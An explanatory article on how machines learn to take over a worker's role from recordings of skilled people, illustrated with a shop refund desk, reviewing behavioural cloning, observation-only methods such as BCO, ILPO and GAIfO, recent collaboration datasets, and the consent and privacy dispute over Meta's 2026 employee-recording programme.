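# Learning Tasks by Watching Recordings of Skilled People Working Together

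## What it means to learn a task by watching

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone else using it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning without reward feedback, where the learner has only an expert's behaviour to learn from and nobody scores its attempts. The expert is called the demonstrator. A recording is the stored trace of the demonstrator at work, and may include video, speech, body movement, screen images or keystrokes.

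*A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can often do a job that they could not write a program to do. With a recording, they can teach the job to a machine without writing any rules. In the simplest case, one person performs a task alone and a machine later does the same. But skilled people mostly work with others, and then the machine has to take one person's place while the others keep working.

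### The refund desk

Suppose a system must learn to do the job of a clerk at a shop's refund desk. For each request, the clerk looks up the order, checks the amount and the receipt, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the request to a supervisor, who approves it or turns it down. The system must learn the job from recordings of the clerk's and supervisor's screens, their keystrokes and what they say to each other. It must then do the job alongside the same supervisor.

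The shop would find it hard to write a scoring rule instead. A reward for money saved would favour refusing everybody, while a reward for happy customers would favour paying everybody. The clerk strikes the right balance by habit, and nobody has written down how. Rajaraman and colleagues give this as the general motive for imitation learning, saying that people can easily describe the behaviour they want in words but find it hard to capture in a hand-made reward.

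The state, written s, is the situation at a given moment, including the amount, the receipt and whether the supervisor is free. The action, a, is what someone does in that state. A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a demonstration is the sequence of states and actions in one run of behaviour. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms within a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. The model consists mainly of the states, the actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next. Imitation learning uses the same model, but the learner doesn't see the reward.

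The learner never sees the reward, but the reward still determines how well it has done. Rajaraman and colleagues define a policy's value as its expected total reward over one episode, and the learner's shortfall as the demonstrator's value minus the learner's. From the clerk's point of view, the supervisor is part of the environment, because when the clerk passes a request on, the next state depends on what the supervisor decides.

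### Behavioural cloning

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which treats the recording as a set of questions with known answers. Each state is a question, and the demonstrator's action is the answer. Ordinary supervised learning then fits a policy that predicts the answers. For N recorded pairs of state and action, the method looks for the policy π that minimises

(1/N) × [ −log π(a₁|s₁) − log π(a₂|s₂) − … − log π(a_N|s_N) ].

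Each term is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Burnwal and colleagues derive the formula from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In each state, the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's splits into two parts. One part depends only on the demonstrator, so the learner cannot change it. The other is the expected value of −log π(a|s). Nobody knows the demonstrator's true probabilities, so the average over the recorded pairs is used to estimate this expected value.

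Suppose the refund recording contains ten requests. Six were for less than 100 dollars, and the clerk paid them all. The other four were for more, and the clerk passed three of these to the supervisor and paid one. In this example, the only states are "small" and "large".

- A policy that gives each of the three actions a probability of one third scores 1.10 on every request (using natural logarithms), so its average is 1.10.
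- A policy that always pays small requests, and passes on large ones with probability 0.75 and pays them with probability 0.25, scores zero on the six small requests, 0.29 on each of the three that went to the supervisor and 1.39 on the large one that the clerk paid. Its average is 0.22.
- A policy that handles small requests in the same way but passes on large ones with probability 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each alternative, averages 0.47. The single large refund that the clerk paid costs it 4.61.

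No policy over these two states has a loss below 0.22. Rajaraman and colleagues note that minimising this loss means choosing actions in each recorded state in exactly the same proportions as the demonstrator did there.

Behavioural cloning has the advantage of needing no model of how the shop works and no practice at the desk. But the cloned clerk will pay one large refund in four at random. The real clerk presumably had a reason for paying; perhaps the supervisor had already agreed out loud. If the state had included speech, the clone might have learned that connection, though it might equally have learned to rely on a coincidence. Zare and colleagues describe this failure, in which a cloned policy does not separate the causes of an expert's actions from things that merely happen alongside them. The ten requests also leave out some situations, such as a customer with a forged receipt. The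 policy has no example to copy in those situations, and once it acts for itself, its own mistakes can lead it into more of them.

### What the learner has to go on

The difficulty of the problem depends on what data the learner has. Behavioural cloning assumes a recording of both states and actions. At the refund desk, a keystroke log nearly provides this, since pressing the "approve" key is the action.

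A ceiling camera records much less. It shows the clerk typing and the customer leaving with money, but not clearly enough to tell which keys the clerk pressed. Learning from a recording like this, which shows states but not the demonstrator's actions, is called learning from observation. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, compare it with the way people learn from one another without knowing the muscle commands behind a movement. The approach is attractive because the internet holds a vast number of videos of people doing things, and hardly any come with a list of actions. But the learner has to recover the missing actions or find a way to do without them.

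Some learners can also try an action and see what follows, or ask the demonstrator about a state they are unsure how to handle. In DAgger, the earliest of these interactive methods, the learner acts and the expert then marks what the right action would have been. Zare and colleagues report that frequent questions tire the human expert, whose answers then become late or inaccurate. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) describes a lighter form of asking, in which the expert takes over for a single step and the learner sees only the resulting state.

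Rajaraman and colleagues proved a limit on how much a learner gains from asking the expert questions, though the gain may still be large in practice. They compared a learner that has N recorded episodes with one that can question the expert throughout N episodes of its own. When the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the second learner's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of plain behavioural cloning. Knowing in advance how actions lead from one state to the next does improve the guarantee. For the refund desk, this suggests that a good account of how the shop and the supervisor respond could help more than being able to interrupt the clerk with questions.

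### From recording to takeover

*Defining the problem of Observation Learning* (2018) divides observation learning into observing and learning. This division is too coarse for a system that will take over someone's job, because "learning" covers both forming a hypothesis about how the demonstrators work and testing it. It helps to split the process into four stages: record, hypothesise, validate and take over.

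Recording people at work already happens on a large scale. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. According to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, and by June the company was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. If people pause the log during awkward or private work, the recording under-represents that work.

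In the second stage, a hypothesis is an explicit, testable claim about what the demonstrators were trying to do or why they acted as they did. For the refund desk, one hypothesis might be that the clerk passes on every request above 100 dollars unless the supervisor has already agreed aloud. People seem to form such hypotheses as they watch and use them to choose whom to watch. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), participants could watch one expert and one novice, with three possible goals. A model based on reasoning about the agents' goals closely reproduced how much participants watched each agent, with correlations of 0.90 for the expert and 0.95 for the novice. Participants shifted their attention to the expert when the novice's position ruled out only a few hypotheses.

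Validation tests the hypothesis before the system is allowed to act on it. In the simplest test, the system predicts what the clerk will do next in recordings that weren't used to form the hypothesis, then checks the prediction against what the clerk did. If the supervisor agrees aloud and the clerk passes the request on anyway, that is evidence against the hypothesis. When rival hypotheses lead to the same predictions about everything in the recordings, only an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows, can distinguish them.

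Takeover happens when the system stops watching and begins to act in a demonstrator's role. The agent in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) watched two people conduct an interview until it could predict every major type of event in the conversation, and then took the part of either the interviewer or the interviewee. Its designers had given it the top-level goals of both roles beforehand, so it did not have to discover what the two people wanted.

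Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions and then take over the work, without stating any hypotheses about it. Users can and should still test the policy on new recordings. A low average loss on these shows that the policy matches the clerk in the kinds of situation recorded. It doesn't show why the policy matches, or therefore whether it will still do so under a new supervisor or after a change in the refund rules. Using hypotheses also has limits, because a system can only test those it can express, and some skills may be impossible to state as hypotheses. Copying may well be the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful and the work never changes.

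### Early history

In 1941 the psychologists Neal Miller and John Dollard argued that people learn by imitation only when they perform the imitated act and are rewarded for it. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested whether 72 nursery-school children could learn without such practice. Some of the children sat making pictures while, across the room, an adult sat on an inflated doll, punched its nose and hit it with a mallet. The children could not join in, so any learning was "purely on an observational or covert basis". Later, in a different room and without the adult, 22 of the 24 children who had seen the attacks reproduced the adult's distinctive acts. Children in the other groups rarely did.

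Albert Bandura's 1965 follow-up separated learning from performance. This time, as Macmillan's psychology textbook describes, the children watched a film. Those who saw the adult punished imitated less than those who saw the adult rewarded or left alone. When the experimenters then offered treats for every act a child could reproduce, the difference disappeared. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, draws the usual conclusion that people can learn without reward, but reward affects whether they show what they have learned. A system at the refund desk also has to learn without reward, because it must learn the clerk's job before doing any of it.

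In *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, Costa and Botelho (2013) applied the idea to programs that watch other programs. Software has no visible body, so they gave each expert agent a readable record of its actions and the conditions in which it chose them. While learning, the apprentice agent proposes an action for each situation the expert faced and compares it with what the expert did. Each proposal has a reliability between 0 and 1. A match raises the apprentice's confidence by that amount and a mismatch lowers it, so wrong proposals with higher reliability lower it more. In this early version of validating before taking over, the apprentice begins to act only when its confidence passes an upper threshold, and it goes back to watching if its confidence later falls below a lower one.

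In one trial, the apprentices learned to show numbers in sign language on a virtual hand. All their actions were appropriate when they were given the same sequence of numbers as the experts, and about 93% were with different sequences. In another trial, an apprentice learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill and reached the top on its first attempt. A reinforcement learner, which received a reward only at the summit, needed 105 attempts. Because the reinforcement learner had nobody to watch, the comparison measures the value of an expert's example more than the relative merit of the two algorithms. The apprentices could also read the experts' actions, and the conditions as the experts perceived them, without error, which would not be possible at a refund desk.

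Work on recordings without actions had begun by 2002, when robotics researchers fixed sensors to people and had humanoid robots reproduce their arm movements. Motion capture followed, with visual markers on the demonstrator's body. Torabi and colleagues observe that both need costly equipment and a willing subject, and neither helps with video that already exists. Advances in deep learning and image recognition then made it practical to learn from raw video, and many more methods appeared. Learning without actions also lets the learner's abilities differ from the demonstrator's. Burnwal and colleagues explain that copying actions requires the two to have the same abilities, so a slow robot cannot learn by copying a fast robot's commands, but it may still be able to reach the same states in its own way. It cannot always do so. The method in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial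 Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) therefore estimates from a robot's own experience which of the demonstrated transitions the robot can carry out, and gives less weight to the rest.

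## What recordings of people at work contain and leave out

No single device would record everything that happens at the refund desk. A ceiling camera misses what is on the clerk's screen, and a keystroke log misses what the supervisor says. Neither shows why the clerk believed one customer and not another. A system can form hypotheses only about things the recording gives some evidence of, so the choice of device limits what it can learn.

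### Four kinds of recording

Body tracking records the positions of people's heads and hands many times a second, usually along with sound. It shows who spoke, who pointed at what, and in what order. The agent that learned to conduct interviews worked from recordings of this kind. Tracking leaves out anything that has no tracked position, such as the amount shown on a screen. It is also fairly rare. *Automatic Analysis of Collaboration Through Human Conversational Data Resources* (Yu, Boritchev and Clavel, 2026) lists 13 collections in which people talk through a shared task. Nine include video, and only three include sensor data.

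A head-mounted camera films roughly what the wearer is looking at. It suits manual work, which a screen recording can't capture. In 2026 some factory workers in India wore cameras on the job to record video for training AI. This kind of video shows an object moving but not how hard the worker gripped it. It also misses whatever is behind the wearer, such as a colleague giving instructions.

Screen capture with input events comes closest to giving both states and actions. A log entry may show a click 400 pixels across and 300 down, but only an image of the screen at that moment shows whether the button there was "pay" or "refuse". Meta's tool for recording its staff took only "occasional snapshots" of their screens, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Any click between two snapshots has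 to be matched to an image that may be out of date. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues instead paired each web browsing action with a screenshot and a structured list of the elements on the page.

Dialogue logs are the easiest to keep and hold the exact words, but they leave out whatever happens outside the chat window. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, measured the effect of this gap. They recorded the screens of professionals working with an AI assistant, then asked other AI models whether each professional had used the assistant's output unchanged, changed it or rejected it. When the models were given the chat log instead of the video, their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 0.07 for outputs used unchanged and fell by 0.07 for rejections. People often reject an output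 without saying so and do the job another way in another program.

### Cutting the stream into events

A raw recording has no marks showing where one action ends and the next begins. Event segmentation divides it into events, each with a start, an end and somebody responsible for it.

Software logs are already partly divided, because each click is a separate entry. Guo and colleagues also logged whether the person or the AI agent had acted, so they could treat each unbroken run of human actions as one event. Suppose the agent takes two actions, the user takes two, the agent takes one, and the user takes one. The user has stepped in twice in six actions, a frequency of 0.33, and has handed control back after one of those two occasions, a rate of 0.5. These calculations would not work for a refund desk where the clerk and supervisor shared a login, because the log would list every action under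 one person.

Video takes more work. In KOLAB, each professional wrote down the steps of the job, an AI model matched the steps to times in the video, and the professional corrected the matches. The researchers and professionals then turned each session into a graph. Each node v is one action, labeled with its actor a(v), either human or AI; the step w(v) it belongs to; and the interval τ(v) from its start to its end. An arrow from u to v means action v followed from action u. Actions that overlap in time become parallel branches.

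The arrows matter because related actions can be many minutes apart. One architect uploaded a building plan about 24 minutes into a session and asked for a room layout. The AI began delivering the layout at 51 minutes, and the architect started rebuilding it in design software at 58 minutes, keeping the zoning and correcting the lobby. A method that linked each action only to the one just before it would not connect these steps.

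Drawing the arrows also involves some guessing about causes. Here is one refund, cut into events:

| Time | Person | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:25 | Clerk | Opens the order |
| 0:20–0:30 | Supervisor | Says the refund is fine |
| 0:30–0:50 | Clerk | Checks the receipt |
| 0:50–0:52 | Clerk | Clicks "pay" |

An arrow to the click from the supervisor's remark means that the remark led to the payment, and one from the receipt means that the receipt did. The recorded times are consistent with either. The size of the events also matters. If the whole minute were one event called "processes refund", the remark would no longer appear separately, and if every keystroke were an event, the system would learn the clerk's typing errors.

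Many older recordings have no labels at this level. In six of the 13 collections that Yu and colleagues list, the judgements of how well people worked together cover only the whole task. These judgements can show a learner that a team did well, but not which moves helped.

### Three datasets of joint work

Three datasets published in 2026 label individual actions or responses. KOLAB and CowCorpus (Guo and colleagues' dataset) record people working with AI. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the third, ALMANAC, which records people working with people.

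| Dataset | Who works with whom | What it holds | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOLAB (Hayati and colleagues) | A professional and an AI assistant | 100 sessions of the professionals' own work, 115 hours | Whether the person adopted, modified or rejected the AI's output |
| ALMANAC (Chen and colleagues) | Two people | 25 sessions of a map-drawing task, 2,987 actions | Each person's reason for an action, and their view of the partner and the shared goal |
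| CowCorpus (Guo and colleagues) | A user and an AI web agent | 400 web tasks, over 4,200 actions | When the user stepped in |

KOLAB's 50 professionals came from 40 occupations, including architecture, law and sound design. They adopted 66% of the labelled AI outputs unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. Lawyers modified 41%, about twice the rate in any other field. KOLAB also tested whether AI models could predict these responses from the video up to the point where the output arrived. Always guessing "adopted" gives an average F1 of 0.27 over the three labels. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half the cases. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not reliably help. Even when the models could see the person's response, Claude scored 0.68 and GPT-6 Astra, again on a subset, 0.71. As of late 2026, a company with thousands of hours of screen video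 can't rely on a model alone to label what its experts accepted and rejected.

ALMANAC uses the Map Task, an exercise from social science. A guide has a map with a route on it, a follower has the same map without the route, and the two exchange text messages until the follower has drawn the route. The guide could watch the drawing live in 13 sessions but not in the other 12. When the route was a quarter, a half and three quarters complete, the program paused for 10 to 20 seconds and asked both people to say aloud what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and what they were thinking. Afterwards, they reviewed their own actions one at a time, with a screenshot of each and the nearest spoken answer as a reminder. They gave a reason for each action in their own words and then answered four multiple-choice questions.

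Chen and colleagues asked AI models to predict those answers. Four general-purpose models were right about the follower's view of the team's goal 64 to 75% of the time, and about the follower's own reason for acting 52 to 60% of the time. They were right about the guide's own reason only 23 to 32% of the time. Guides plan the route and watch for misunderstandings, but they put little of that in their messages. Similarly, a supervisor at the refund desk knows things that the clerk doesn't and passes on only the conclusion.

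In CowCorpus, 20 users each did 20 web tasks with an AI agent that they could pause or overrule. Ten tasks were the same for everybody and ten were the user's own. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past awkward menus, and to enforce preferences they hadn't stated. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until the agent chose the wrong one. The users fell into four styles: some rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some came in late and finished the job themselves. With 20 users, each style describes only a handful of people. Even so, training on the data improved models' accuracy at predicting when a user would step in by more than 60% over the untrained versions, and users in a live trial rated agents trained this way 37% more useful.

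None of the three collections shows skilled people doing their real jobs together. In KOLAB, people do their real jobs with an AI partner, and in ALMANAC, human partners copy a line on a map. The older collections don't provide this either, since 11 of the 13 that Yu and colleagues list are of games, lessons or meetings.

### Reasons, side conversations and rare cases

The toothpaste example shows why unspoken reasons are so hard to record. If nobody violates a preference, the recording contains no sign of it. Similarly, if every receipt in the refund recording is genuine, the clerk's method of spotting a fake never affects what the clerk does, so the system can't learn the method from that recording.

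Asking people to explain their reasons helps, whether during the task or afterwards. Hayati and colleagues encouraged their professionals to think aloud, and used the transcripts to build the graphs and decide on labels. Thinking aloud records reasons while they are fresh, but it may also slow people down or change how they work, and it reveals little about skills so habitual that the person no longer notices them. Explaining afterwards doesn't disturb the work, but it relies on memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget, or invent a sensible reason after the fact, so they compared what participants said during the task with the reasons they gave afterwards. The two accounts scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning when they came from the same person, and 0.33 when they came from different people at the same point in the task. The later accounts therefore keep something of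 what that person was thinking at the time, although a person can give the same wrong explanation both times.

Off-screen talk is a simpler problem, because a microphone would capture much of it. Chen and colleagues avoided it by allowing only text communication. Real offices can't do that, and their decisions often depend on what was said off screen. An annotator with only the refund desk's screen recording would have to guess why the clerk paid a large refund without passing it on, though the clerk could explain if asked soon enough.

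Neither method helps much with rare cases, because the recording often contains none to explain. Suppose one request in 500 comes with a forged receipt. A recording of 200 requests has a 67% chance of containing no forgeries, and a recording would need about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Researchers' own procedures can make this worse. KOLAB's participants chose their problem and planned its steps before the recording began, which leaves little room for emergencies. The shop could stage a forgery or ask the clerk how they would handle one, though people don't always do what they say they would.

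### Who counts as an expert

A system that learns by copying will copy bad work as faithfully as good work, so the skill of the people recorded matters. KOLAB recruited its 50 professionals by word of mouth and through two hiring websites. Of these, 37 rated themselves advanced or expert, but 26 had three years' experience or less. Participants also rated the quality of their own results, and gave them the top mark more than half the time. ALMANAC does not claim that its participants were experts. They recruited one another, and their finished drawings scored an average of 0.66 out of 1 for overlap with the correct route.

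How much expertise the demonstrator needs depends on the skill. Meta wanted its models to learn to use drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and almost any office worker is good enough at those. Judging a doubtful refund request takes more expertise, so a shop might keep only the recordings of clerks whose decisions later proved sound.

Choosing recordings by their results also has a drawback, because it removes those in which something went wrong and somebody put it right. KOLAB includes failures, such as a session in which a sound designer waited almost 20 minutes for the AI to analyse a video and by then had finished most of the work that he or she had not handed over. The researchers encouraged participants to use the AI at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second, so the recordings are a poor guide to how often professionals would choose to ask for help.

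### Consent and the Meta recordings

Participants in KOLAB volunteered for 100 dollars and chose which work to show. By contrast, when Meta announced its Model Capability Initiative for US staff in April 2026, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told them there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, 2026).

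Meta wanted the recordings to teach its models more than how to use menus and shortcuts. In a memo that Khaleej Times quotes, Bosworth described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review it. He wanted the agents to learn from the moments when staff felt they had to step in, which is the kind of information CowCorpus collects. Meta said it would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content, but it didn't say which content it would exclude.

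Meta staff worried that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). That fear was understandable, since Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, as The Straits Times reported in *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Opponents said the 30-minute pauses the programme offered in June did not go far enough, and their petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

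Quartz (2026) reported that later in June an employee filed a security complaint because other staff could access sensitive data from the programme. According to a company notice, 45,000 database tables were exposed. They included private conversations and performance data, according to the WIRED article that appears as the University of Georgia's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and it paused the programme to investigate. In September Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended, that Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings, and that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

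Letting staff choose whether to be recorded addresses their main objection, but it doesn't give everyone in the recording that choice. A private conversation includes at least one other person, a refund clerk's screen shows customers' names and purchases, and a camera on a factory worker's head films whoever is nearby. KOLAB's researchers removed personal details before publishing their videos. Yu and colleagues found that many recordings of students learning together are unavailable to outsiders because of privacy concerns. Consent also affects what a system can learn, since the people who volunteer and the work they are willing to show may not be typical of the job.

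## Working out actions the recording does not show

A video of the refund clerk's screen shows an order marked "open" and then marked "paid", but not what the clerk did in between. Behavioural cloning needs an action for every state, so it can't use the video on its own. Researchers get around this in three main ways. They infer the missing actions and then clone them, give each kind of change a code and work out later which actions produce it, or ignore actions and reward the learner for causing the same changes as the demonstrator.

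For example, suppose a clerk can pay a refund by clicking "pay" or by pressing Ctrl+Enter. Both change the screen from "open" to "paid" in exactly the same way. Clicking "refuse" changes it to "refused". The video, which does not show the mouse pointer, covers ten requests that look alike on screen. The clerk paid six, always with the keyboard shortcut, and refused four.

### Inferring the action from its effect

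An inverse dynamics model estimates p(a|s,s′), the probability that someone took action a, given the state s before it and the state s′ after it. To build one, the learner needs some examples in which the action is known. The method that Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, call BCO has the learner produce these examples itself:

1. Before seeing any demonstration, the learner acts at random and stores each state, action and next state.
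2. It fits a model that gives the highest possible probability to the actions it took.
3. It applies the model to each pair of consecutive states in the demonstration and keeps the most probable action.
4. It trains a policy on the demonstrated states and the inferred actions by behavioural cloning.

If more practice is possible, the learner can run this policy, add the new transitions to its store and repeat the last three steps.

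In simulated tasks, BCO was competitive with methods that were given the demonstrator's real actions. After 1,000 steps of practice, it balanced a pole on a cart as well as the demonstrator did. After 500,000 steps, it made a four-legged "ant" run almost as well as the leading method of the time. It did worse than the other methods at driving an underpowered car up a hill. BCO has the advantage that its practice comes before the demonstration and need not be specific to the task. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, the inverse model used only the arm's state, so it could be reused for other tasks with the same arm.

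At the refund desk, suppose the learner practises on a copy of the software. On 100 open requests it clicks "pay" 30 times, presses Ctrl+Enter 10 times and clicks "refuse" 60 times. Forty requests end up as "paid", 30 of them through clicks, so the model gives a click a probability of 0.75. In general,

p(a|s,s′) = p(s′|s,a) q(a|s) / Σ_b p(s′|s,b) q(b|s),

where q is the policy that produced the practice data and the sum runs over all possible actions b. Clicking "pay" and pressing Ctrl+Enter both lead to "paid" with certainty, so the estimate depends only on how often the learner tried each. It says nothing about the clerk's habits. BCO labels all six payments as clicks, and its clone clicks "pay" 60% of the time. This is harmless if the two actions really are equivalent. But if Ctrl+Enter also prints a receipt, which the video doesn't show, the clone's customers will leave without one.

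BCO's weak point is its random practice, which may never reach the states that matter. If a refund requires the right clicks on three screens in a row, random clicking will seldom reach the last screen, so the model will have little basis for labelling what the clerk did there. Burnwal and colleagues add that random practice can be risky where mistakes have serious consequences.

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an inverse model on human play instead of random practice. The team paid contractors to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. The best model learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings. On contractor recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The team then gathered about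 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, kept the 70,000 or so that were clean enough, used the model to label them with actions, and trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

Labelling needs much less data than cloning because the inverse model also uses what happened after the action. It is fairly obvious that somebody paid once "paid" appears on the screen, whereas predicting whether the clerk will pay requires knowing how the clerk judges requests. In Minecraft, the inverse model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. Models trained on 100 hours of contractor play produced labels about as useful as those from models trained on larger sets, and Baker and colleagues estimated that enough contractor data would cost about $2,000.

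The cloned policy could chop down trees and turn the wood into crafting tables, but it averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, it could also make stone tools. The best-known result came after a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The policy then obtained the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. Reinforcement learning without the video training earned almost no reward.

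### Coding the change before knowing the action

In BCO, the learner practises first and studies the demonstration afterwards. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019) reversed this order in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* so that the learner would need much less practice. Their method, ILPO, assumes that a small set of latent actions accounts for the changes in the recording. A latent action is a code, z, for one kind of change, and at first nobody knows which real action it corresponds to.

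For each recorded step, a network G predicts the change in the state, Δ = s′ − s, once for every code. Training corrects only the prediction that came closest:

L_min = min over z of ‖Δ − G(s,z)‖².

Suppose a change to "paid" counts as +1 and a change to "refused" as −1. If the network made only one prediction for all ten requests, it would settle on their average, 0.2, which describes neither outcome. If it instead makes a prediction for each of two codes, and training corrects only the closer one each time, one prediction can settle on +1 and the other on −1.

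Meanwhile, ILPO learns a latent policy π(z|s), the probability of each code in each state. It does this by bringing the weighted average of the predictions close to what happened:

L_exp = ‖Δ − Σ_z π(z|s) G(s,z)‖².

In the example, the best fit gives "paid" a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

The codes are not yet linked to keys or buttons, so the learner now practises briefly. It takes an action, sees what changes, finds the code whose prediction is closest to that change and learns that the action is one way to produce that code. Clicking "pay" and pressing Ctrl+Enter both match the code for "paid". Because the learner mostly repeats its current best guess, it will probably settle on whichever it finds first. ILPO therefore establishes only that the clerk did something that pays, which is all the video supports. However, it always acts on the most probable code, so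 it would pay all ten requests unless something on the screen distinguished them.

With 50,000 recorded states, ILPO matched the demonstrator within 100 steps of practice at balancing a pole and at swinging up a two-link arm. BCO was slower on both. In CoinRun, a platform game that the learner sees as raw images, ILPO did better than BCO but worse than the demonstrator, and some runs learned nothing because of unlucky starting values. ILPO did better with five codes than with seven, even though the game has seven actions, probably because the demonstrator rarely used some of those actions. It did poorly with one code because every action then looked the same.

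ILPO also assumes that actions come in separate kinds and that each has one predictable effect, so it suits button presses better than continuous movements such as steering. Later work has applied latent actions to much larger collections of video. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) as an example that needs no action labels for the videos. This method then uses a smaller set of labelled robot data to connect its codes to real movements.

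### Rewarding the same changes

In *transition matching*, the learner never works out what the demonstrator did. It practises until the changes it causes look like the changes in the recording. The best-known version is GAIfO, which Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, built around a classifier, D. The classifier receives pairs of consecutive states, some from the demonstrator and some from the learner, and gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the number towards 0 for the demonstrator's pairs and towards 1 for the learner's. The full objective is

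min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s,s′)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,s′))].

Here π is the learner's policy, πE is the demonstrator's, and each E is an average over the transitions its policy produces. The learner acts for a while, the classifier trains on the new pairs, and reinforcement learning then improves the policy using −log D(s,s′) as the reward. This reward is highest for transitions that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. The cycle repeats until the policy stops improving.

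Suppose the learner at the refund desk pays 90% of requests, while the clerk paid 60%. A perfectly trained classifier gives each transition a score equal to the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the learner's and the clerk's frequencies.

| Transition | Clerk | Learner | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" to "paid" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| "Open" to "refused" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

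Refusing brings a higher reward, so the learner refuses more often. When it pays 60% of requests, D is 0.5 for both transitions and both rewards are 0.69, so the learner gains nothing by changing further.

This calculation ignores whether the learner clicks or uses a shortcut. A learner that always clicks "pay", one that always presses Ctrl+Enter and one that alternates all receive the same reward, provided they pay equally often. Torabi and colleagues recognise that several policies can produce the same transitions, and accept this because they aim to reproduce the demonstrator's effect on the world. The difference that goes undetected is called inverse dynamics disagreement, which is how far the learner and the demonstrator differ in p(a|s,s′). Burnwal and colleagues explain that it accounts for the gap between GAIfO's objective and that of GAIL, the equivalent method that uses actions.

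In simulation, this gap mattered little. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, and far better than BCO at making simulated bodies hop and walk. BCO's policies seemed to go wrong early, before the bodies started walking. GAIfO can correct such errors because it runs its own policy throughout training. When the demonstrations were raw images, GAIfO fell short of the demonstrator but matched a learner that was given the same kind of images and the true reward. The images may therefore have limited its performance.

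A drawback of GAIfO is that it needs fresh attempts from its current policy and can't easily reuse old ones. Its classifier can also be unstable to train. Practising at a refund desk would require either a realistic simulation of the shop or real customers, many of whom would be treated badly. Burnwal and colleagues also describe offline versions, such as LobsDICE, that replace the practice with a stored collection of transitions, in which the actions must be known but needn't be good.

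### When somebody else causes the change

The tests of BCO, ILPO and GAIfO each used a single demonstrator. When a clerk and a supervisor work together, the supervisor causes some of the changes on the clerk's screen. For example, a request may change from "waiting" to "approved" while the clerk is doing nothing.

An inverse model that attributes every change to the clerk will wrongly infer a clerk action from the supervisor's approval. It needs a "no action" label and training examples in which other people change the screen. ILPO would probably assign approval its own code, but none of the learner's actions would produce that code. GAIfO would reward the learner for approvals, which it can influence only by choosing which requests to pass on. That might teach it to choose well, but a stricter new supervisor would lower its reward even if it behaved exactly as the clerk had.

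The remedy is to record who did what. If the recording includes the supervisor's screen, the system can match each approval to the person who gave it before it infers the clerk's actions.

### A different viewpoint or a different body

These methods also assume that the learner's states look like the demonstrator's. That assumption fails when a ceiling camera records the demonstration and the robot sees the scene from the desk, because the pixels in the two views may barely match.

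One solution is to translate the demonstrator's view into the learner's. Matched pairs of images would make this easy, but they are rarely available. Burnwal and colleagues describe a method that instead uses unmatched recordings of other tasks and requires that an image translated into the other view and back match the original. The translation may still carry over details irrelevant to the task.

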